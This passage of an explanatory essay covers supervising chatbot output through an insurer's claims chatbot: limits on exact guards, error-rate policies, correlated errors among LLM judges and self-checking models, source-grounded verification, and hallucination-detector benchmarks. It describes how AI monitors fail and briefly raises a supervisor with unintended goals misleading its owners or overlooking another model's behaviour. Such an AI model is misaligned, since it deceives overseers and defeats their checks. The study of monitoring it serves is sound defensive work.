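These steps determine in finite time whether a given string is permitted, so they are an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, no exact guard can exist either, however good the engineering and even if the guard is a language model. Any guard for an undecidable policy must also err on infinitely many strings. If it erred on only finitely many, say a thousand, an engineer could correct those verdicts by hand and have an exact guard. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted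 outputs.

Whether an output contains a banned phrase is decidable, because a simple program can read the output once and report whether any phrase on the list occurs. The insurer could ban "we will pay today" and enforce the ban perfectly, but "the money will be with you this afternoon" would still pass the check.

The policy "never say anything false" is undecidable. Because a full generator can produce every statement about whole numbers that involves addition and multiplication, an algorithm enforcing the policy would have to classify all of them as true or false. A program could then go through these statements in order and print exactly the true ones, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, proves is impossible. Narrower policies about truth can be decidable. For example, an algorithm can determine the truth of any statement about whole numbers that involves addition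 but not multiplication.

### What the theorem leaves open

No deployed chatbot is a full generator, because each has a maximum output length. It therefore has finitely many possible outputs, and a finite table could in principle list the correct verdict for each. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply in that case. This is little help in practice, because an alphabet of 30 characters gives about 10^1477 strings of 1,000 characters, and although a correct table exists mathematically, nobody knows its entries. For an undecidable policy, there is also no general method that takes any length limit and produces the correct guard for it.

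The theorem also doesn't show how often a guard will err in use, since the infinitely many strings it gets wrong might be ones no customer ever sees. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of use, there is a guard that never releases a forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as you like. It passes the permitted strings from a large enough finite list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. An insurer could build a small version by having staff approve a few hundred standard answers and restricting the chatbot to those. Freely written answers rarely repeat word for word, so a list covering them would be impossibly long, and someone would still have to judge every entry.

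For the insurer, two obstacles matter more than undecidability. The first is that the formal policy is a fixed set of strings, while the truth of many ordinary sentences changes. "You have nine days left to file" may be true today but will be false tomorrow, so a usable rule has to apply to the sentence together with the customer's file and the date. The second is that some facts, such as the state of the customer's ceiling, aren't in any file. The theorem mainly refutes the sales promise that a general guardrail can catch every false statement and block nothing else, but it doesn't show that supervisors work badly.

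### Policies written as error rates

Amer and colleagues conclude that when a forbidden output is defined by its meaning or effect, it is better for the policy to set a tolerated error rate than to require that the model never produce that output. The policy should specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate and under what conditions of use, and who reviews the mistakes. It should also state whether the rate assumes ordinary users or people trying to get a forbidden answer.

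For the insurer, "the chatbot must never give a wrong deadline" might become: "In answers to home insurance customers about claims, at most 1 in 1,000 released answers may state a wrong deadline, and the supervisor may hold at most 2 in 100 correct answers. Staff will measure both rates every month on a random sample of conversations." These figures are invented, but unlike the original sentence, they let the insurer work out how many errors it is accepting. If the chatbot answers 200,000 such questions a year, that is up to 200 wrong deadlines. The insurer can then decide whether that number is tolerable and how to compensate customers who relied on a wrong deadline.

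The limit on held answers matters as much as the limit on errors, because a supervisor could meet the error limit by holding every answer. Amer and colleagues add that a blocked output may contain a warning or a remedy.

A limit of 1 error in 1,000 claims is much looser than a limit of 1 bad answer in 1,000. If each answer contains seven claims, the first limit allows as many as 7 bad answers in 1,000. An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose that 1% of questions concern an unusual type of policy, and the chatbot gets 20% of those wrong but only 0.1% of the others. The overall error rate is then only about 0.3%. The insurer could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each type of policy.

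Different kinds of output also need different limits. An unauthorised promise of payment could bind the insurer or leave a customer with a bill, so its limit should be far stricter than the one for a clumsy summary. "Never" is still suitable for rules that a program can check exactly, such as a ban on printing a full account number in a known format, and for rules about actions. The chatbot may sometimes promise a payment in words that the supervisor fails to recognise, but the payment system can refuse every unauthorised transfer.

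## Whether a supervisor makes different mistakes from the model it checks

A supervisor can meet a tight error limit only if it catches the mistakes its generator makes. Yeomans would not allow another language model as the supervisor, because the two would share mistakes. Several research groups have measured this overlap since 2025 and found it large. It is less clear how much a different design reduces the overlap, but giving the supervisor its own evidence seems to help more.

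### How often two checks fail together

Suppose the insurer runs two checks on its chatbot's answers, and each misses 10% of false statements. If the misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of false statements pass both. Multiplying the miss rates assumes that a false statement that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other false statement to get past the second.

The general formula drops that assumption. If p1 and p2 are the miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, the share of false statements that pass both checks is:

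p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The first term is the probability that both miss a false statement if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance, which is r times the product of the two standard deviations, where an event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. Of 1,000 false statements, 46 get through, compared with 10 if the misses were independent.

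Lowering the correlation, r, can help as much as improving the second check. With r at 0.4, cutting the second check's miss rate from 10% to 5% still lets 3.1% of false statements pass both checks. Keeping the miss rate at 10% and lowering r to 0.2 lets 2.8% pass both.

The formula also applies to a generator and its supervisor. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the supervisor, relying on its own knowledge, would also get 100 wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, they would get 46 of the same questions wrong, though the supplier could truthfully advertise the supervisor as right 90% of the time. The supervisor might still flag some of the chatbot's errors on those 46 questions, because its own wrong answer may differ from the chatbot's. The risk of missed errors therefore also depends on how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

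### Nine judges and two effective votes

One popular remedy is a panel of language-model judges, which assess other models' output and vote on each item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel's size helps. The panel's nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven developers. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A supervisor does similar work when it detects that "Claims must reach us within 14 days" contradicts "You have 30 days to file". One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

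Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of judges. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can never raise the number above 1/φ, about 2.6.

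The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer, but these nine were right on only 90.9% of the 319 pairs where they all agreed.

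The result held on two further datasets of 1,000 items each, where the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes and the best single judge clearly beat it. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised their average correlation, to 0.456. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

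Some of this overlap arises because Kohli chose datasets known for human disagreement, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings that most people did not share. But the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Sets of ten human labels provided between 4.0 and 5.8, although this comparison somewhat favors people because they also supplied the correct answers. Newer models have replaced most of the nine judges, and a panel of current models might do better or worse.

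### Related models and stronger models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions, to see whether models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. An insurer's chatbot writes free text and can be wrong in many more ways, so two models may match exactly less often there, though both could still easily make a common mistake such as "30 days".

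This agreement distorts the scores that one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider. The key also gave more accurate models scores that were too low, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

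Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that resemble them, even when another company made them. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers needed a measure of similarity that removes this effect. Their starting point is:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

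Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, the score is 0.5. The researchers' refined version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

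Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. But a weak supervisor has problems of its own. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) examined models that turn ordinary questions into database queries. A strong enough separate judge predicted which queries were right better than the common method of having the generator answer several times and trusting the most frequent answer. The judge's advantage shrank when the generator was stronger than the judge, probably because a stronger generator's errors are subtler. The insurer therefore wants a supervisor at least as capable as its chatbot, but the most capable models are also the most likely to share the chatbot's remaining errors.

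### A model that checks its own work

Shared mistakes should be most common when the same model generates and checks an answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with wrong answers that six models gave to questions about medical images. Models judged these answers in a fresh session, without being told which model had written each one. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer that they had produced themselves, even after the analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient overall and some wrong answers being harder for every judge to detect.

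Asking the same checker several times does little to catch such errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the problem by giving each wrong answer its own probability of passing a check. If every error has a 10% chance of passing, only 0.1% of errors pass three checks. If instead the checker always accepts 5% of errors and accepts each of the rest about 5% of the time, it still misses about 10% on the first check, but just over 5% pass three checks and about 5% would pass a hundred. The paper concludes that a checker must be tested on errors that the generator really made. A supervisor might do very well on errors that a tester invented and still accept most of the chatbot's own.

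Measurements of what a second model adds are not conclusive. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and chance could explain the difference, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Claude had also inserted the errors on instruction, so they are not the natural mistakes that the work on verifier cascades calls for.

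Song's results suggest that a fresh session alone achieves little. Reviewing in a new session instead of the original conversation raised the F1 score from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A different model also raises false alarms of its own. An automatic classification attributed 136 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to reviewers treating the generator's own features or tools as non-existent. An insurer's supervisor could likewise reject a true statement about a product launched after the supervisor was trained.

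### Whether a different kind of system helps

If language models tend to make the same mistakes, a different kind of checker might not make them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any prose. The comparison used about 5,000 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

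The decision models were often as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but the two kinds of model tended to be wrong on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of ratings, and compared them with the answers of three language models. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of the 252 verdicts. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, given how often each model chose that answer on comparable items. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

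This counts against the idea that a checker is independent because it doesn't write text, but it is not a clean test of Yeomans's rule. The Decider is itself a language model, which Perplexity made by training an existing one, Qwen3.8-27B, further for this task. Jev's maker does not disclose Jev's training data. Most of Jev's confident errors were also on items where the human raters disagreed, so some may be reasonable judgments that all the systems share. The Decider's results on a set of learners' essays were an exception, because the language models repeated its wrong scores no more often than chance would predict. They were still wrong about every one of those essays, usually by a larger margin.

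Software engineers faced the same problem with the idea that several teams could write the same program separately and let the versions vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested it. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if they failed independently. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, and every version also depended on the same specification.

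Monperrus's test and the database study both found that language models can be useful judges, so these results don't support an outright ban on using them as supervisors. They support a narrower rule, that the insurer should not assume a supervisor is independent just because it has a different brand, output format or development team, and should measure how often the supervisor makes the same errors as its own chatbot.

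### Architecture, training data, evidence and inputs

"Independent" can refer to several parts of a supervisor, and each one prevents different shared mistakes.

| Separate part | Example at the insurer | Shared mistake it can prevent | Mistake that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Ordinary code compares two numbers | Both systems misjudge the comparison | The policy document is out of date |
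| Training data | The checker learned from insurance contracts | Both repeat a deadline common on the web | This customer's contract is unusual |
| Evidence | The supervisor opens the policy itself | Both rely on a faulty memory | The supervisor misreads the clause |
| Inputs | The account system supplies the policy number | Both consult another customer's policy | The account record is wrong |

The limited evidence on architecture is mixed. Goel and colleagues compared a model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, with several transformers of similar size. Its mistakes were fairly similar to those of a transformer from its own family, Falcon3, and the researchers suggest that training data may matter more than architecture. But their figures also offer some support for the view that architecture matters more. Among models trained to follow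 instructions, the Mamba model scored about 0.06 for similarity to transformers from other developers, while the Falcon3 transformer scored about 0.16. This is one small comparison, and it cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training data.

A supervisor with its own evidence does not need to know the answer in advance. If it opens the policy and finds "14 days", it can see that 30 is wrong, even if both it and the chatbot would have guessed 30. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a format in which every important claim by an AI system carries a reference to its source and a procedure for checking it. For a measurement or a quotation, the procedure fetches the source and compares it with the recorded value or passage, without using a model. The check gives the same result each time, but it shows only that the claim matches the source.

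Engineers can easily overlook inputs because they often pass the chatbot's working material straight to the supervisor. If the chatbot retrieves three passages from the policy but misses the one with the exclusion, a supervisor that receives the same three passages will find the answer well supported. The supervisor needs to run its own search, starting from the customer's question and account.

### Sending agreement to a source

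*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that sources can help more than additional votes. In the study, three small language models from different developers judged short factual claims from memory. Half the claims were true, and the rest had a number or a name changed to make them false. For altered numbers, the correlation between the judges' misses was 0.40. All three judges accepted the same 15.9% of the altered numbers that a stronger model could detect, about three times the share expected if their misses were independent.

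A common safeguard sends a claim for further checking when the judges disagree, but it cannot catch a false claim that all of them accept. Zhou and Lin's method first measures, on claims with known answers, how often the judges miss the same errors. If the overlap exceeds fixed thresholds, the system sends every claim that the majority accepts back to the same three judges, this time with a source document.

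Without sources, a majority of the judges accepted 42.7% of the claims with altered numbers. Extra checks only when the judges disagreed reduced this to 20.1%, and the new method reduced it to zero. The judges were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the evidence and the instruction to compare the claim with it. But the new method never reconsidered a rejected claim, so it accepted only 58.1% of the true ones. When the judges had a source for every claim, they accepted all the true claims and none of the false ones.

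These sources were ideal because each directly contradicted the altered claim. On scientific claims, a simple search program often failed to find the relevant passage. Acceptance of false claims still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to around 30%. Even with the correct scientific sources, the judges' misses were still somewhat correlated. In one test, sources increased errors on false claims that contradicted themselves. The judges accepted 1.3% of these from memory and 13.8% with sources, perhaps because they were checking the claim against the document and not checking whether it was consistent with itself. Zhou and Lin do not guarantee that agreement is safe when their method raises no alarm.

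Selective checking makes sense when sources are expensive to obtain. The insurer already holds the customer's policy, so it has little reason to ask judges for an opinion from memory before checking deadlines and amounts against it.

### Independence through training

LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to make a supervisor independent by changing how it learns. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using its "Scientist AI" as a guardrail that would evaluate other AI systems' answers and actions and block harmful ones. LawZero is concerned that today's models may pick up goals nobody intended because they learn by imitating people and then by earning approval. A supervisor with such goals might mislead its owners or overlook the same behaviour in the model it checks.

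*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. Before training, a program relabels ordinary text, so that "claims are due within 30 days" becomes "this website said that claims are due within 30 days". The model then has to estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. This could reduce a major source of shared error, because the model would no longer treat frequent repetition as proof.

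Training also scores the model only on how well it explains a fixed body of data, never on what happens after it gives an answer, so it has no incentive to give answers that change the world in its favour. When the finished model serves as a guardrail, separate code uses it to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold.

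The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose use behind the guardrail would make a specified harm too likely:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that random initial settings could produce are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues measure neither quantity. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours such coordination.

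The inequality is only as reassuring as those two arguments. The design also depends on a relabelling program, and the paper lists requirements for it but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues answer several objections. One is that most text outside science consists of what people say, so the model would rarely see confirmed facts in ordinary subjects and might not learn to judge them. They reply that the model must always consider whether a reported claim is true, but accept that only experiments can show whether this works. Another objection is that a model may hold beliefs it does not express. Requiring explanations in plain language would expose some of these, but they concede that the problem is not fully solved.

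For the insurer, the most important limit is that the safety argument covers a predictor that pursues hidden goals but explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A disinterested model could still give 30 days as the likely deadline if it has never seen the customer's policy. Nobody has yet shown that it shares fewer factual errors with ordinary language models than they share with each other.

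### Independence and access

An outside supervisor normally sees only what the generator writes. If it could also read the generator's internal activity, the numbers computed while producing an answer, it might detect doubt or concealment that doesn't show in the text. For a closed model, this requires the cooperation of the maker, who decides which measurements outsiders may take and can change the model or withdraw access. Boeing's regulator similarly depended on the company for information about MCAS.

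Each way around this has a drawback. The insurer could use a model whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public and inspect it without permission, but the best such models are some months behind the leading closed ones. The maker could run the internal checks itself and report the results, but the insurer would then be relying on the company whose product it wants to check. An outsider could also feed the finished answer to an open model and read that model's activity, but this gives only indirect information about the model that wrote the answer. Technical access also doesn't make a supervisor independent of the maker in who owns it or who pays it.

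Measuring shared mistakes requires much less access. Goel and colleagues point out that measures based on a model's answers work even when the developer keeps the weights secret, and their own measure can be computed without the model's probabilities. The insurer can therefore collect errors its chatbot has actually made and count how many a proposed supervisor accepts, without help from the developer of either system.

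Internal access is also of limited use for catching confident mistakes. If training has made the chatbot confident that the deadline is 30 days, its internal activity may show no sign of doubt, so even a perfect reading of that activity would not reveal the mistake. Checking the answer against the policy document still would, because the document gives the deadline as 14 days.

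## Checking whether a claim is supported by a source

A supervisor has to identify what the chatbot claimed and find the clause that governs it before it can compare "30 days" with the 14 that the policy allows. It can make a mistake at either of those first two steps. Researchers have built several kinds of detector for this work, but the published scores are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform at an insurer.

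### What it means for a source to support a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives the most careful definition of groundedness. It calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies particular passages with it and an ordinary reader agrees, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s", where P is the passages and s is the statement. For example, "According to clause 8 of your policy, you have 14 days to file a claim" passes if clause 8 gives that deadline.

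The test needs a statement that makes sense on its own once the reader knows the date. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says of George Harrison, "he was 25 years old". The statement needs his name and, because he was 25 for only one year, it also needs to say when. A reader can check "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, even if it never mentions his age. Support can therefore depend on arithmetic and background knowledge, and readers may disagree about how much of either to allow.

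The definition deliberately leaves open whether the source is right, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate measurement. It also allows for more than two answers. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers measure hallucination detection, distinguishes claims that the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. One clause of the policy contradicts the 30-day deadline, and the supervisor could take the correct figure from that clause. The policy leaves undetermined whether a professional needs to look at the damage, so the supervisor could not use it to correct that sentence.

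### From an answer to a verdict

A full check splits the answer into claims, restores missing context, finds the relevant passage, judges whether it supports each claim and combines the verdicts.

A language model usually does the splitting. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Your policy covers burst pipes and damaged carpets, and you have 30 days to claim." If the splitter leaves this as one claim, a checker that finds the clause on burst pipes may approve all of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern repeatedly in its own system's errors. Splitting too finely can lose a condition, as when "The policy covers burst pipes if somebody was living in the house" becomes "The policy covers burst pipes" and "Somebody was living in the house". The splitter also has to set aside text that nobody can verify. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating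 examples and hypothetical cases as claims can unfairly lower a model's score.

Restoring context means turning "You have 30 days for that" into a complete statement that says what "that" refers to. If the customer has asked about both a burst pipe and a stolen bicycle, the program may attach the deadline to the wrong one, and then even a correct verdict from the supervisor applies to a claim the chatbot never made.

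Next, a search program looks for the passage that supports or contradicts the claim, typically by ranking passages on shared words or similar meaning. Ranking on shared words can pick the wrong passage, since the insurer's policy may say "notify us of a loss" where the chatbot wrote "file a claim", while "30 days" appears in a clause about cancelling the policy.

Splitting claims may make verdicts worse if this search fails. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex claims that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller ones. Splitting improved a language model's verdicts on the original posts when the model received each small claim with the sentences that people had picked out for it. When the model received the same full set of articles with every small claim, splitting did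 not help and often made the verdicts worse. The insurer would need software to match evidence to each small claim, which people did by hand in this experiment.

A checker that reads only the relevant passage can wrongly conclude that the source supports a claim. In a home insurance policy, for example, the clause that covers burst pipes may be several pages away from the exclusion for empty houses. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the term "undercutter" for cases where a passage supports the claim on its own, but a missing condition or other context defeats it. The paper labels these cases separately, but its checking method does not solve them.

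The last step combines the verdicts, and a strict rule rejects the whole answer if any claim fails. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of good claims, independently of one another, an answer with seven good claims passes with probability 0.98⁷, or about 87%, so the supervisor wrongly rejects about 13% of such answers. A rule based on the average would pass an answer with six supported claims out of seven, even if the unsupported one is the deadline. The average also changes with how many claims the splitter produces, which is why Belikova and Rykov treat splitting as part of the measurement. Akhter and colleagues found that an "undecided" verdict on a small claim does less damage to the combined result than a definite wrong one, so a checker that cannot interpret a clause should return "undecided" rather than guess.

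### How researchers score detectors

Several teams have tested detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from source material. The answers include replies to questions, summaries and descriptions of data records, and people marked the parts that the source did not support. All six models date from 2023. Of the 2,700 answers in the test portion, 34.9% have at least one marked error.

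The usual score for a detector is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The detector gives each answer a number for how suspicious that answer is. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher number than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two bad answers get 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad answer has the higher number in five of the six pairs of one bad and one good answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

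This score does not depend on the threshold at which a detector raises a flag or on how common errors are. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but the insurer cannot tell from it how many flags will be false alarms.

### Text-matching rules and HALO

The simplest detectors search the source for the words or numbers in a claim. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes rules of this kind in HALO, a design from the company FlowX.AI for checking the output of business software that uses language models. In the paper's example, a model reads a claim document and reports a total of €1,234.56. The figure scores 0.30 if it appears in the document, plus 0.40 if it is beside a label such as "Total Due:", 0.15 if it is a valid amount of money and 0.15 if its size is plausible. The correct figure scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and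 reports €1,243.56, the score drops to 0.30. Another rule checks that the individual items add up to the total.

The label deserves its large weight. If the insurer applied similar rules to deadlines, and "30 days" appeared in the clause about cancellation, the chatbot's wrong deadline would score 0.60, and only the missing label would reveal the error.

HALO has six layers. The model answers from approved documents, inside a fixed workflow that limits what it can do. Text-matching rules and a language-model judge check the output, and the system declines to answer or calls in a person when the support is weak. The system also logs every step, monitors continuously for a decline in quality, and tests corrections before adopting them. Răduță and colleagues describe the share of errors that reaches the user as the product of the layers' separate miss rates. This is true only if the layers miss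 errors independently, which checkers often don't.

Răduță and colleagues tested only the rules and the judge on RAGTruth, using a simplified version of the rules written for the experiment. The rules had an AUROC of 0.640, compared with 0.846 when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and 0.843 when GPT-5.4-mini was. Averaging either judge's score with that of the rules made the result slightly worse. They call the rules a strong detector for structured data, citing an F1 score of 0.776 on descriptions of data records. But about 64% of those descriptions contain an error, so flagging every one would give an F1 score of 0.78.

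Discarding the half of the answers with the least support under the rules raised the share of error-free answers from 65.1% to 76.0%. Almost a quarter of the remaining answers still contained an error, far short of the "zero hallucination" in the paper's title. The paper also gives an invented example, with invented figures, of an insurer whose hallucination rate falls from 0.28 to 0.08.

### Entailment classifiers and language-model judges

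An entailment classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained to decide whether one text implies another. It can detect that "notify us within a fortnight" contradicts a 30-day deadline, although the two share almost no words. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.663 for one such classifier, MiniCheck, on RAGTruth. A related detector, LettuceDetect, marks the individual words that lack support. It was trained on RAGTruth's own training answers and reached 0.864.

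Classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar documents. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted false statements in peer reviews, the reports that researchers write about one another's papers. Four ready-made checkers, most of them built on entailment or similar comparisons, were right about whether a review contained a planted error 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Checking a statement about a paper can require combining information from the method section, a results table and an appendix. Claims about an insurance policy may be similarly hard to check because of its definitions, exclusions and cross-references.

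A language-model judge receives the source, the answer and an instruction to look for unsupported statements. How well it works depends heavily on the model. HALO's judges scored about 0.84, while the four smaller models that Rathmayr and colleagues tested scored between 0.418 and 0.728. They tried only one form of instruction, though, and better wording might have helped. Judges also do better with short texts. In Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 judged 80% of single sentences correctly but only 58% of whole reviews. This is a good reason to split answers, despite the problems that splitting causes.

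Some detectors don't use a source. They ask the chatbot the same question several times and flag answers that vary, so they can miss errors that it repeats. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) report that one model, asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, answered "baseball" each time, but he plays football. Disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for wrong answers that varied, but only 0.34 to 0.55 for wrong answers that a model mostly repeated. Much of that gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, but a smaller gap remained when they measured variation in other ways. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model and the questions.

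### Probes on a model's internal states

A probe is a small program that reads a language model's internal activity. Most probes read the model that wrote the answer, but Rathmayr and colleagues give the finished answer to a separate open model, the observer, and read the observer's internal activity.

The observer reads the source passages, the question and the answer once, without generating any text. For each piece of the answer, it produces thousands of numbers at every layer of its network. The probe averages the numbers from a layer near the middle over the whole answer and condenses the result to 512 values. It then converts a weighted sum of those values into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported. The weights come from training on 15,090 RAGTruth answers that people had already labelled. Reading one answer takes between 60 and 198 milliseconds on a data-centre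 chip, depending on the observer's size.

The probe's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.879 to 0.894 across four observer models. The same four models did poorly as judges, so their internal states contain information missing from their stated verdicts. Averaging the best probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the AUROC to 0.924, which suggests that the two catch partly different errors.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | Learned from RAGTruth answers | Source |
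|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | 0.640 | No | Răduță and colleagues |
| MiniCheck (entailment) | 0.663 | No | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Four small judges | 0.418–0.728 | No | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges | 0.846 and 0.843 | No | Răduță and colleagues |
| LettuceDetect (marks words) | 0.864 | Yes | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Grounding Probe | 0.879–0.894 | Yes | Rathmayr and colleagues |

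The detectors that beat the stronger judges had all been trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same collection. An insurer without such a set would probably do better to start with a good judge.

The probe was weaker on summaries, where its AUROC was 0.770 to 0.838. In *SIRIN* (2026), a set of detection tools, probes on another model showed a similar pattern and scored 0.849 to 0.880 on questions and data records, but 0.765 to 0.828 on summaries. The probe also did worse where errors were rare. About 10% of the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained an error, and on answers from these two models, the probe with the largest observer had an F1 score of about 0.40, compared with 0.763 on the whole test set. Rathmayr and colleagues make no claim about medicine, law or finance.

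### Why benchmark scores mislead

Some detectors score well because the test reveals the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, most of which look for signs of error in a model's internal states or word probabilities. In four of its six datasets, the text given to the model already contained the correct answer or a false one. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without examining any model. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

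Most established methods performed close to chance once the researchers controlled for this flaw. The main exceptions were probes trained on labeled examples, which scored about 0.91 on HaluBench, a dataset without the flaw.

One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusions looks too pessimistic. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their own results table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. SAPLMA, an older probe, scored 0.46 in their test, while Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.70 to 0.78 for it on RAGTruth tasks in *OpenHalDet*. The Grounding Probes and *SIRIN* results also contradict the claim. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, which left 400 for training, so their probes may have had too few examples to learn from.

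Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under identical conditions, and no type of detector was best everywhere. For one small Llama model, methods based on text alone, on word probabilities and on internal states all averaged about 0.66. On summaries, the averages for each type were between 0.54 and 0.61 across all four models. A detector's score could also vary widely depending on which model wrote the answers. One probe, PRISM, scored 0.80 on RAGTruth tasks when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers and 0.60 when Qwen3-8B did. The labels for wrong answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

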